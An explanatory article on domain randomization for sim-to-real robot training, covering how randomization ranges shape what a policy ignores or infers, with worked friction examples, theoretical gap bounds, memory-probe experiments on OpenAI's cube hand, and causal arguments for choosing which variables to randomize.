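# How domain randomization ranges specify what a policy ignores in sim-to-real training

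## What domain randomization is

Domain randomization is a method for training robots in simulation. Throughout training, an engineer randomly varies the simulator's properties, such as friction, weight, delay and lighting, so the robot's control software trains in many slightly different worlds rather than one built to match reality. If the software learns to cope with all of them, it has a fair chance of coping with the real machine too. Engineers have trained drones, robot arms, five-fingered hands and running humanoids this way. The engineer chooses which properties vary and how far, and that choice determines much of what the finished robot can handle.

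### Policies, episodes and rewards

A policy is a function, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in observations (joint angles, object positions, camera images) and outputs actions (commands to the robot's motors). In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. Each attempt at the task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. At every step the robot receives a reward, a number defined by the designer to score how well it is doing. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

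Rewards can be very simple, as they were in two projects from the AI company OpenAI. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table. The arm received −1 at every step until the puck was within 7 cm of its target, and 0 from then on. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. The reward at each step was the angle by which the block had turned closer to that orientation, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the block.

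The block-turning policy needed about 100 years of trial and error, which a cluster of 384 machines simulated in roughly 50 hours. A physical hand would not survive that much use; OpenAI's kept breaking during the tests alone. *CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016) points out that a drone has to hit some obstacles before it can learn to avoid them. Crashes in simulation do no damage. The simulator also holds the exact position of every object, so it can supply correctly labelled images in any quantity. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) used such images to train a network that finds objects on a table.

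### Why one fixed simulator is not enough

A policy that does well in a single fixed simulator tends to do worse on the real robot, and is often useless there. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap, or the reality gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), traces the underlying errors to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, wrongly estimated parameters, and the division of continuous motion into discrete time steps. OpenAI's simulated hand left out many physical effects. It applied torque directly to the joints, while the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated all contacts as contacts between rigid bodies. When Peng and colleagues sent identical commands to a real robot arm and a simulated one, the joints followed visibly different paths.

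Small simulator errors can do more than make a policy slightly worse, because training searches for whatever earns reward in the simulator as it stands. Suppose the simulated friction is exactly 0.8 in every episode. A grip that works only at 0.8 then earns as much reward as one that works on any surface, so training does not favor the sturdier grip. Training will often find shortcuts created by quirks of the physics engine as well. Muratore and colleagues also note that friction is hard to model and simulators often have too little of it, so the policy learns motor commands that are too weak to get the real robot moving.

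System identification, which estimates simulator parameters from measurements of the real system, helps by making the simulator more accurate, and OpenAI calibrated its hand model with some care. But Muratore and colleagues report a consensus that greater accuracy alone will not close the gap between simulation and reality. Domain randomization trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each inaccurate in a different way.

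### The training objective

Collect all the adjustable simulator parameters into one list of numbers, the vector $\xi$ (xi). One value of $\xi$ fixes one simulated world: this friction, this mass, this delay. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable weights of the policy. The expected return of the policy in that one world is

$$J(\theta, \xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \theta, \xi\right],$$

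where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks $\theta$ to make this number large for one fixed $\xi$. Domain randomization puts a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ over worlds and maximizes the average:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right].$$

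That outer average is the only difference, as Muratore and colleagues say. In practice, the computer draws a $\xi$, configures the simulator with it, runs an episode, uses the rewards to adjust $\theta$, and draws again. The policy does not receive $\xi$ as an input, since nobody can read it off the real robot.

Because the objective is an average, it can hide failures. If a policy always fails in the most slippery 5% of its training worlds and always succeeds in the rest, it still succeeds in 95% of episodes.

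Redrawing parameters once per episode is a convention with good practical reasons but, as Muratore and colleagues note, no rigorous theoretical justification. In their example, if the side lengths of stacked cubes changed at every time step, the cubes would lose contact or sink into one another, and the stack would move without being touched. Quantities that do vary within an episode in reality can be redrawn more often. Peng and colleagues redrew the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step, but kept masses and damping constant throughout each episode.

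### Ranges and support

In most schemes, $p(\xi)$ gives each parameter its own interval, the randomization range, and the computer draws each value independently. The support of the distribution is the set of all parameter combinations that training can produce. This set is a rectangle for two parameters and a 95-dimensional box for the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomized. The box includes combinations that nobody examined, such as the lightest forearm with the stiffest elbow.

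Two schemes can have the same support and still train quite different policies, because the distribution inside the ranges also matters. In the puck experiment, the damping of each joint ran from 0.2 to 20 times its default value and was drawn on a logarithmic scale, so half of all draws fell below 2. With uniform draws over the same range, about half would have fallen above 10. A few parameters have no end points. Andrychowicz and colleagues added a normally distributed error to gravity, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² in each direction. The support is therefore infinite, although errors above 1.2 m/s² almost never occur.

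Support matters because the usual argument for the method rests on it. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, write the argument's premise as $P_{DR}(\phi_{real}) > 0$, with $\phi$ where this section has $\xi$: the parameters of the real world have a positive probability under the training distribution. (For continuous parameters any single point has probability zero, so they ask for a positive probability over a region around the real values in which no policy's performance changes much.)

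This premise is stronger than it looks because it assumes that some setting of the simulator behaves like the real robot. In OpenAI's experiments, the edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole on the robot hand. The simulated hand had no screw hole, and no value of friction or mass would produce one. Andrychowicz and colleagues applied small random forces to the simulated block to stand in for effects they had not modelled. This is a reasonable patch, but random forces do not reproduce the way an edge catches in a hole. It is safer to read the premise as "some simulated world comes close enough".

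### Visual and dynamics randomization

Visual randomization changes what the cameras record but not how objects move. It commonly varies surface textures, lighting and camera position. Tobin and colleagues gave every object, the table and the robot random colours, gradients or checker patterns, none of them realistic. They varied the number, position and direction of the lights, and placed the camera at random within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm around its approximate real position. They kept the table height fixed because a single uncalibrated camera gave the network little information for estimating height. Their detector therefore had to work with a table of any colour but could rely on the table being at that height.

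Dynamics randomization varies the properties that affect what happens when the robot acts, typically including friction, mass and the delay between command and movement. The table compares some of the ranges from the two OpenAI projects.

| Simulator parameter | Peng and colleagues: arm and puck | Andrychowicz and colleagues: hand and block |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of robot links | 0.25 to 4 × default | 0.5 to 1.5 × default |
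| Joint damping | 0.2 to 20 × default | 0.3 to 3 × default |
| Controller or actuator gain | 0.5 to 2 × default | 0.75 to 1.5 × default |
| Friction | 0.1 to 5 (puck, absolute value) | 0.7 to 1.3 × default (all surfaces) |

Although the two teams overlapped and worked less than a year apart, the arm project's damping range spans a factor of 100 and the hand project's a factor of 10. Calibration may be part of the reason. The arm project did very little of it, while the hand project centred many of its ranges on calibrated values, which perhaps let it keep them narrow.

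### From noisy controllers to a block-turning hand

The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to 1995, when Jakobi and co-authors added random noise to simulated sensors and motors during training and achieved what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. More recent methods mostly randomize the simulator's parameters.

In 2016, Sadeghi and Levine trained a collision-avoidance policy in simulated hallways with random textures, lights and furniture. They then used it to fly a real drone with one ordinary camera through two university buildings. The drone averaged 27 metres between collisions in the building with the wider hallway. In another flight it crashed into a reflective glass door, a kind of object the simulated hallways did not contain. In early 2017, Tobin and colleagues gave the method its best-known rationale, which is that with enough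 variability in the simulator, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation". Their detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

Peng and colleagues then randomized the simulator's physics. On the real arm, a policy without memory pushed the puck to its target in 67% of trials after randomized training and in none after training in a fixed simulator. A policy with memory reached 89%. Each policy was tested in only 10 to 28 trials, but a gap between zero and 67% is unlikely to be due to chance.

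In 2018, OpenAI trained a policy for a robot hand with both kinds of randomization. Using motion-capture positions, the hand completed a median of 13 successful rotations in a row with all randomizations and 0 with none. Removing only the physics randomizations reduced the median to 2. The ten trials behind the median of 13 ranged from 1 to 50 rotations. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that when OpenAI retested the fully randomized policy the following year on modified equipment, its median was 2.

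### One comparison, with and without

The Rubik's cube project also provides probably the cleanest demonstration of the effect. Its vision network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three camera images. It learned from labelled images rather than from reward, so its objective replaces return with prediction error, still averaged over $\xi$. Akkaya and colleagues trained the network three times with randomized rendering and three times without, and reported the best run of each.

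Without randomization, the network's orientation error was 3.95 degrees on simulated images and 128.83 degrees on real ones. The latter is no better than guessing, since two random orientations differ by about 126 degrees on average. Its position error rose from 3 mm to 69 mm. For the randomized training, OpenAI's automatic domain randomization (ADR) set the ranges, widening each one while the network still performed well. The orientation error was then 6.52 degrees on simulated images and 7.81 degrees on real ones, and the position error on real images was 6.5 mm.

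The network trained without randomization had lower orientation errors in simulation, so an engineer who saw only those errors would have picked the wrong network. It presumably did better there because it had learned to use details of the rendering that real photographs do not share. How much simulated accuracy a designer should give up for this robustness depends on how wide the randomization ranges are.

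### The method in 2026

Domain randomization is now routine. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid to sprint entirely in simulation, and the real robot averaged 7.14 m/s over 100 metres on an athletics track. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained a two-armed robot on wheels for kitchen jobs, such as putting a mug in the sink, using only simulated data with broad randomization. That robot learned from automatically generated demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) still calls reinforcement learning in simulation "the workhorse" for robot hands that turn objects. It also describes DrEureka, a system in which a language model designs randomization distributions that work as well as human-designed ones.

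Now that domain randomization is routine, the choice of ranges gets little discussion. The sprinting paper covers its randomization in one sentence that begins with the word "standard", names friction, actuator parameters, body mass and centre of mass, and leaves the ranges to an appendix. Muratore and colleagues remark that the details of randomization are crucial but rarely discussed in papers.

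A line in such an appendix might read "friction, 0.3 to 1.0". It could mean that the real floor's friction lies somewhere in this interval, that the policy should behave the same way on every floor in the interval, or that the robot should not be used on floors outside it, such as ice. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the method in roughly the second sense, as varying things that are irrelevant to the decision. That description suits wallpaper but not friction, because a robot that runs the same way on wet tile as on rubber will fall over. The notation doesn't show which meaning is intended, and the designer may never have chosen one.

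## What a range tells the policy to ignore, and what it tells it to work out

A randomization scheme specifies every simulator parameter, at least implicitly, because any parameter it doesn't randomize keeps the same value in every episode. How a parameter's setting affects the policy depends on the kind of parameter and on whether it has a range.

The policy may rely on a fixed parameter, as Tobin and colleagues' object detector could rely on the height of its table. Designers should therefore fix a parameter only if they are content for the robot to depend on it.

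A randomized nuisance variable changes what the policy observes but not which action is right, so the policy should ignore it. For a robot that picks up cups, the colour of the table is one such variable. If two camera images differ only in that colour, the policy should send the same motor commands for both.

When a dynamics parameter is randomized, the policy should succeed across the whole range, but it may have to act differently at different values. A driver who stops at the line on both wet and dry roads brakes earlier on the wet one. So a friction range of 0.3 to 1.0 does not guarantee that the policy ignores friction.

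Values outside a range have zero probability under $p(\xi)$, so they add nothing to the average that training maximizes. A policy may happen to work at those values, but training does not optimize for it.

All this describes what the designer wants the policy to do. Training only maximizes the average reward over the range, so the policy can fall far short of that goal, even on a very simple task.

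### One push

A robot must push a puck once so that it slides exactly 1 m. A puck launched at speed $v$ slides $v^2/(2g\mu)$ metres, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. If $w = v^2/(2g)$ is the strength of the push, the puck slides $w/\mu$ metres. The right push is therefore $w = \mu$, which is 0.2 on a slippery floor and 0.6 on a rough one.

The policy has no observation that depends on $\mu$, so it amounts to a single number $w$, the same on every floor. If training minimizes the expected squared error, the quantity to minimize is

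$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{w}{\mu} - 1\right)^2\right] = w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mu^2}\right] - 2w\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mu}\right] + 1.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1/\mu]}{\mathbb{E}[1/\mu^2]}.$$

When $\mu$ is uniform between $a$ and $b$, the numerator is $\ln(b/a)/(b-a)$ and the denominator is $1/(ab)$, so $w = ab\,\ln(b/a)/(b-a)$. The table compares a fixed value of 0.4 with two ranges centred on it. The last column is the root-mean-square error over the training range.

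| Friction in training | Push $w$ | Slide at $\mu$ = 0.2 | Slide at $\mu$ = 0.4 | Slide at $\mu$ = 0.6 | Typical error in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.400 | 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.67 m | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.396 | 1.98 m | 0.99 m | 0.66 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.330 | 1.65 m | 0.82 m | 0.55 m | 0.31 m |

With the narrow range, the policy pushes almost as if friction were always 0.4. On a floor with $\mu = 0.2$, the puck slides nearly twice as far as it should. Training could not have prevented this because the expectations cover only friction values from 0.35 to 0.45. For the same reason, adding a cliff edge 1.5 m away on the slippery floor leaves the best $w$ at 0.396.

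The wide range includes 0.2, yet the puck overshoots by 65 cm there. It also stops 18 cm short at $\mu = 0.4$, where the narrow-range policy was almost perfect. The wide-range policy pushes more weakly because the same excess in $w$ carries the puck three times as far at 0.2 as at 0.6. A policy can therefore do badly on a floor that lies well inside its training range. This one has found the least bad compromise without learning to cope with friction. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in robot policies, which often become overly conservative when the randomization is wide.

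Randomizing the floor's colour would have had no such effect, because colour does not appear in the expected error. The best push is the same whatever range of colours the designer chooses.

### A test push

Now suppose the robot makes one test push before the push that counts. It pushes with $w = 0.04$ and measures the slide. If the puck moves 20 cm, then $\mu = 0.04/0.20 = 0.2$; if it moves 10 cm, $\mu = 0.4$. For the second push, the robot sets $w = \mu$ and the puck stops at 1 m. If the measurement is exact, the error is zero for both ranges.

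The policy must remember the result of the test when it makes the second push, so in the terms of the theory it has to be a history-dependent policy. Without memory, it would have to use the same push on every floor in the range 0.2 to 0.6, and widening the range would force a worse compromise. Memory removes the need for that compromise because the policy can tell the floors apart and choose its second push accordingly.

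The end points of the range still matter. The rule $w = \mu$ holds on any floor, but a neural network has to learn it from examples. When $\mu$ is between 0.2 and 0.6 in training, the test push slides the puck about 7 to 20 cm. If the puck slides 40 cm on a patch of ice, the network has never been trained on a slide that long, and we can't predict whether it will push correctly.

Memory is also different from feedback. Suppose the robot can push as often as it likes and sees how far the puck is from the target, but remembers nothing. It could scale its compromise push to the remaining distance, setting $w$ to 0.33 times that distance. At $\mu = 0.2$ the puck overshoots by 65 cm, then by 42 cm on the way back, and is still 7 cm off after six pushes. A policy with memory could use the first push as its test and get the second one right. This may partly explain why Peng and colleagues' arm did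 better with memory than without, even though it could correct its pushes as it went in both cases.

### What theory guarantees for a policy with memory

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved theorems that formalize this intuition. They model each simulated world as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The worlds share states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition probabilities. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks a world uniformly at random. The policy then acts in it for $H$ steps without being given the world's identity.

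Two idealizations carry much of the weight. Chen and colleagues assume that one of the simulated worlds, $\mathcal{M}^*$, behaves exactly like reality. They also assume that training finds the history-dependent policy with the best possible average return. They then measure the sim-to-real gap, which for them is the shortfall against the best policy for the real world:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}.$$

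Here $V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the highest possible expected return in the real world, and $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ there. Elsewhere, "sim-to-real gap" means the drop in performance between simulation and reality. Since the reward is at most 1 per step, the gap cannot exceed $H$. The average loss per step stays constant if the gap grows in proportion to $H$, and shrinks towards zero if the gap grows more slowly.

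| Simulated worlds | Sim-to-real gap |
|---|---|
| $M$ worlds, any two clearly different somewhere | at most $O\left(D M^3 \log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4\right)$ |
| $M$ worlds, some perhaps nearly alike | at most $O\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$ |
| Infinitely many worlds, smooth near the real one | at most $O\left(D\sqrt{d_e H \log(H\mathcal{N})}/\nu + L\epsilon\right)$ |
| $M$ worlds, worst case for any policy | at least $\Omega\left(\sqrt{DMH}\right)$ |
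| Some mistakes impossible to undo | can reach $\Omega(H)$ |

$S$ is the number of states, and the diameter $D$ limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. "Clearly different" means that any two worlds have at least one state and action for which their next-state probabilities differ by at least $\delta$ in total. In the row for infinitely many worlds, $\nu$ is the probability of drawing a world within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, $L$ limits how fast the return changes over that distance, and $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complicated the family of worlds is. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reports a tighter bound for clearly different worlds, which grows as $M^3\log(MH)$.

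In their proof, Chen and colleagues construct a policy by hand that visits the states where the candidate worlds behave differently, rules out the worlds that fit the results poorly, and then acts optimally for the one that is left. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ in every world. The domain-randomized policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses over all $M$ worlds add up to at most $MC$. At worst, all of that loss falls in the real world, so the gap is at most $MC$, even though nobody knows what the trained policy does.

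The $\sqrt{H}$ comes from worlds that are nearly alike. No test can tell them apart in a few steps, but mistaking one for the other reduces the reward only slightly at each step.

To see why memory is essential, suppose the puck task repeats $H$ times in one episode, with the puck returned to its starting point after each push. On the floor with $\mu = 0.2$, the memoryless policy trained on the wide range makes the same 65 cm error every time, so its total loss grows in proportion to $H$. A policy with memory makes one bad push and then $H-1$ good ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that for any policy without memory, the gap grows in proportion to $H$ in the worst case.

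The requirement that real tasks most obviously break is that the robot can get from any state to any other. In Chen and colleagues' counterexample, the policy starts by choosing one of $M$ actions. One action leads to reward at every later step and the rest lead to none, the policy cannot go back, and the right action is different in each world. Memory doesn't help because, as with the single push, the policy has observed nothing it could remember before it acts. A robot hand that drops its cube is in much the same position, so the bounds do not cover it.

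Even when every mistake is reversible, the policy may never run the test it needs to find the best action. Chen and colleagues construct a case with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives less than 0.25 in every world but one, where it gives 1. For an episode of 100 steps, their construction uses 405 worlds. Trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in each of 404 worlds, or more than 101 in total, and can gain at most 50 in the remaining world. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries it. If the real world is the exceptional one, the policy loses 0.5 at every step without finding out, even though that world was in the training set.

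For the same reason, $\nu$ is in the denominator of the bound for infinitely many worlds. With ten independent parameters, a neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each range has a probability of one in ten billion, and the bound becomes far larger than $H$, so it guarantees nothing. A designer therefore can't use the theorems to predict how often a hand with dozens of randomized parameters will drop something. The theorems are more useful as a list of conditions for memory to help: the worlds must differ in ways the policy can observe, the policy must be able to recover from what it does while finding out, and worlds like the real one must be common enough in training.

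### A teacher that knows the answer

Reinforcement learning can in principle discover a test push by itself, but many designers help it by supplying privileged information, which consists of parameter values that the simulator holds and the real robot will never have. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses this information in Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for four-legged robots that combines a base policy with an adaptation module.

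Byrd and colleagues built a version of the method for comparison and trained it in two stages. First, a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning with the hidden parameters among its inputs. Because these include friction, it can learn a different gait for ice than for concrete. Then a student, which isn't given the hidden parameters, learns to estimate them from the recent history by supervised learning, with the true values from the simulator as targets. On the robot, the estimates replace the true values.

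In the puck example, the teacher would quickly learn $w = \mu$. But it would never make a test push, because it already receives $\mu$ as an input, so a student trained only on the teacher's attempts would have no measurement to learn from. Walking mostly avoids this problem because every step that slips or sinks provides a measurement. Kumar and colleagues trained their policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a real A1 robot over sand, pebbles, stairs, long vegetation and slippery ground, without fine-tuning.

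Byrd and colleagues' method, PrivilegedDreamer, also learns to estimate the hidden parameters explicitly, but does so while the policy is still training. It extends DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment and trains the policy inside that model. A separate memory network estimates the parameters from the history and passes the estimates to both the model and the policy. In one of the five simulated test tasks, a robot arm has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right. The mass is drawn from 0.2 to 1.0 times its default, and a policy that ignored it would do the task poorly even with a firm grip on every object.

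PrivilegedDreamer scored 555 on the sorting task. The best of the other published methods in the comparison scored 230, and plain DreamerV2 scored 168 even though it also has memory. Memory makes inference possible, but it does not ensure that the policy infers the right thing. Rapid Motor Adaptation scored 82, but this is weak evidence about the method because its scores varied enormously between runs, and Byrd and colleagues suspect that two million training steps were too few for it.

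On a ball-throwing task, a simpler algorithm that did not estimate the ball's mass beat PrivilegedDreamer by 946 to 789. Byrd and colleagues point out that the policy has only a few steps in which to estimate the mass and predict the flight, which makes the task similar to the single push.

### What OpenAI's cube policies remembered

In OpenAI's Rubik's cube project, Akkaya and colleagues trained a policy without a teacher and never showed it the value of any simulator parameter. The policy had an LSTM, a network layer that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. During training, ADR widened the ranges to 6 to 14 m/s² for gravity, 0.049 to 0.066 m for cube size, and 36 to 158 g for cube mass. These ranges included conditions that nobody expected the real hand to meet, such as a gravity of 6 m/s². Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that a network of limited size cannot memorize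 a separate solution for every world when the worlds vary this much, so it has to learn to adapt.

To check whether it had, they ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, and timed every flip. The first flip took longest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster. The timings include only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hard worlds would have dropped out early, and the average time would have improved even for a policy that learned nothing.

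Some of those 1.6 seconds probably reflect the cube's starting position rather than memory. Each trial begins with the cube in a random position, and the first flip leaves it in a better one. Erasing the memory mid-trial separates the two effects because the cube stays where it is. When Akkaya and colleagues did this after the 10th and 30th flips, the next flip took much longer, though not as long as the first, and then the times fell again. The failure rate stayed close to zero.

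They also tried the reverse, redrawing all the randomized parameters and leaving the memory alone. Flips slowed down again, and the policy failed more often than it had after its memory was erased, presumably because it was acting as if the old parameters still applied. This matters for any robot whose load or grip can change while it works.

In a third test, they disabled a random joint partway through each trial. Failures jumped, then declined as the policy adjusted, but it never performed quite as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. Even in those trials, it did worse than with an intact hand.

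These tests show that the policy uses its memory, but not what the memory holds. To find out, Akkaya and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the LSTM's memory whether a given parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, the probe did little better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. As the hand manipulated the cube, the probe's accuracy rose above 80% for cube size but reached only 50 to 60% for cube mass.

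A finer probe sorted cube size into eight equal bins, each about 2 mm wide. Its uncertainty levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to guessing among four bins, compared with 3 bits for guessing among all eight. Most of the improvement came in the first 5 seconds, about the time of the first flip. The policy seems to have formed a rough estimate of the cube's size and then stopped refining it, perhaps because a better estimate would not have changed its actions.

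Wider ranges were associated with more inference. Among four policies trained to turn a plain block, the probe's accuracy for block size was 68% for the policy with the narrowest randomization and 83% for the policy with the widest. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the ranges may not explain the whole difference.

Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy stores what matters for the task, and that the cube's mass affects the difficulty of turning a face less than its size does. The block policy stored more about mass, which it had more use for because it also tossed its block around. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the memory might hold the mass in a form that a small network cannot read. Still, the cube policy most likely worked out the cube's size and largely ignored its mass. Both ranges appear in the same table in the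 same format, so a reader could not have told from the table which property the policy would ignore.

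## Choosing which variables to randomize: the causal test

Before training, a designer can often tell which variables a policy should ignore by working out what each one causes. A list of ranges does not show which variables these are.

### Table colour and target position

A robot arm has to touch a target on a table, guided by a camera. The colour of the table and the position of the target both affect the image, but only the position affects where the arm should go. A causal graph shows this with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects:

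$$\text{table colour} \rightarrow \text{image} \leftarrow \text{target position} \rightarrow \text{right action}$$

In the causal graph, an arrow leads to the right action from the target position but not from the table colour, so position is a task-relevant variable and colour is a nuisance variable. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) defines the ideal policy as one where $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$. In this example, $u$ would be the position and $v$ the colour, so given the position, the colour should not change the probability of any action $a$.

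The policy has to learn this from pixels, which mix the two variables together. To see what can go wrong, suppose the network has already extracted the target position $t$ and the table brightness $c$, and outputs the reach $\alpha t + \beta c + b$. The right reach is simply $t$. If training sets $b$ so that the average error is zero, the expected squared error is

$$(\alpha - 1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c) + 2(\alpha - 1)\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(t, c).$$

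In a single scene the brightness never changes, so both terms that contain $\beta$ vanish and the training loss is the same for every value of $\beta$. If training happens to end at $\beta = 0.5$, the policy works perfectly on the training table but misses every target by half a unit on a table one unit brighter. A real network might similarly learn to detect "whatever isn't brown".

Training on several scenes can be worse than training on one if the table's colour is correlated with the target's position. Suppose the designer builds a few scenes by hand, and the table is brighter the further right the target is. If $c$ equals $t$ in suitable units, the error reduces to $(\alpha + \beta - 1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t)$. This is zero for the policy with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, which uses only the table's colour.

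Drawing the colour at random, independently of the position, makes the covariance zero and keeps the variance of $c$ above zero. The error then has a single minimum, at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. In causal terms, the draw is an intervention because it sets the colour independently of its usual causes.

The same fault occurs on real robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour. The policy made mistakes when the background was always white, the colour associated with horizontal pulls. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the demonstrations that paired white with horizontal pulling, and rebalancing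 the data brought the success rate to 84%. Another method attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present in many of them but did not cause them. In a simulator, the designer can avoid the need for this diagnosis by randomizing the background colour independently of whether a book is stacked on top.

### Editing the picture or changing the scene

In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) ask when editing an image can replace an intervention in the world. Their example is a set of photographs in which cows mostly stand in pastures and camels in deserts. The country where a photo was taken influences both the animal and the landscape, so it is a confounder, a common cause that links two variables even though neither affects the other. A classifier trained on these photos may fail to recognize a cow in a desert, and a direct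 intervention would mean taking a cow there.

Let $h_d$ stand for the features that come from the surroundings, $h_y$ for those that come from the animal, and $f_X$ for the process that turns both into an image. Ilse and colleagues require

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f_X(h_d, h_y)\big) = f_X\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d), h_y\big),$$

where $\mathrm{aug}$ is the random edit, or augmentation, and $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$ is a random intervention on the surroundings. They call this condition intervention-augmentation equivariance. For the robot arm, photographing the table and then recolouring it in the image must give the same picture as repainting the table and then photographing it. A filter that shifts every colour in the image fails this condition if it also recolours the target.

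A simulator lets the designer carry out the right-hand side of the equation directly. It repaints the table before rendering the image, so the target keeps its colour, and the light reflected from the table matches the new paint if the renderer models it. The designer still has to choose the right features to change. Ilse and colleagues admit that in practice there is usually no way to check whether an augmentation covers all of $h_d$ or leaves $h_y$ unchanged.

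One partial check is to train a classifier to guess which environment an image came from, then select the augmentation that makes its guesses least accurate. On its own, this criterion would favor painting every image black, so someone must first list sensible augmentations.

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, describe when augmentation is enough. One of their examples is a network that screens photos of the retina for an eye disease at different clinics. Room lighting affects the photo but does not cause the disease, though the two may still be associated, for example if staff leave the lights on for patients with poor sight. Wang and Veitch call such a variable a spurious factor. They assume that clinics differ only in how strongly spurious factors are associated with the disease, while the causal relationships stay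 the same.

Their Theorem 9 has two requirements for the transformations. Each must be label-preserving, so that its result is an image the same eye could have produced under a different value of the spurious factor. Brightening the photo qualifies, but erasing a damaged blood vessel does not. Together, the transformations must also cover every value the factor can take. Either of two training procedures then finds the best predictor among those whose output never changes with the spurious factor:

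- Ordinary training on the transformed images works if the factor is purely spurious. This means that someone who knew the factor's value and the part of the image it doesn't affect would learn nothing more about the label from the rest of the image.
- Training on the original images also works if the network must produce exactly the same internal representation for an image and all its transformed versions. The factor then need not be purely spurious.

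Estimating a target's height is an example of why the first procedure needs its extra condition. Suppose the height can't be determined from the target's outline in a single camera's image, but can be determined from its shadow and the direction of the light. A network trained under randomized lights may learn to use the shadow, so its output depends on a part of the image that the lights affect. The second procedure prevents this, so the network loses a useful clue about height.

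Domain randomization resembles the first procedure. The theorem concerns predicted labels, so it fits an object detector more directly than a policy, where the right action would have to serve as the label. It is also hard to cover every value. Wang and Veitch point out that designers usually cannot list every variation in advance, and that deep networks sometimes memorize the transformations they see and fail on new ones.

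### Where the idea comes from

The link between interventions and invariance comes from statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a method for finding the direct causes of an outcome from data collected in several settings. If a model predicts the outcome from all its direct causes, its errors follow the same distribution in every setting, provided that nobody has intervened on the outcome itself. The method, invariant causal prediction, fits a model to every subset of the measured variables and rejects the subsets whose models have errors that change between settings. It then keeps only the variables that appear in all the remaining subsets.

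In the robot arm example, the outcome is the correct reach, and the candidate causes are table colour and target position. Colour follows position in one setting and is random in another. Colour alone predicts the reach well in the first setting but badly in the second, so the method rejects it. The method keeps position alone. It also keeps the pair, because colour gets a weight of zero when position is included.

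The empty subset, which predicts the same reach every time, can survive too. If the targets are spread over the table in the same way in both settings, its errors don't change. The surviving subsets then have no variable in common, so the method returns nothing. Adding a third setting with more widely spread targets eliminates the empty subset and leaves position as the answer. The theory therefore requires interventions on the real causes as well as on the nuisance variables.

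For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on each candidate variable is enough to identify the direct causes. They prove a similar result for a single experiment that disturbs all the candidates at once, which is closer to domain randomization. With data from only one setting, their method identifies no causes, much as one fixed scene could not determine $\beta$.

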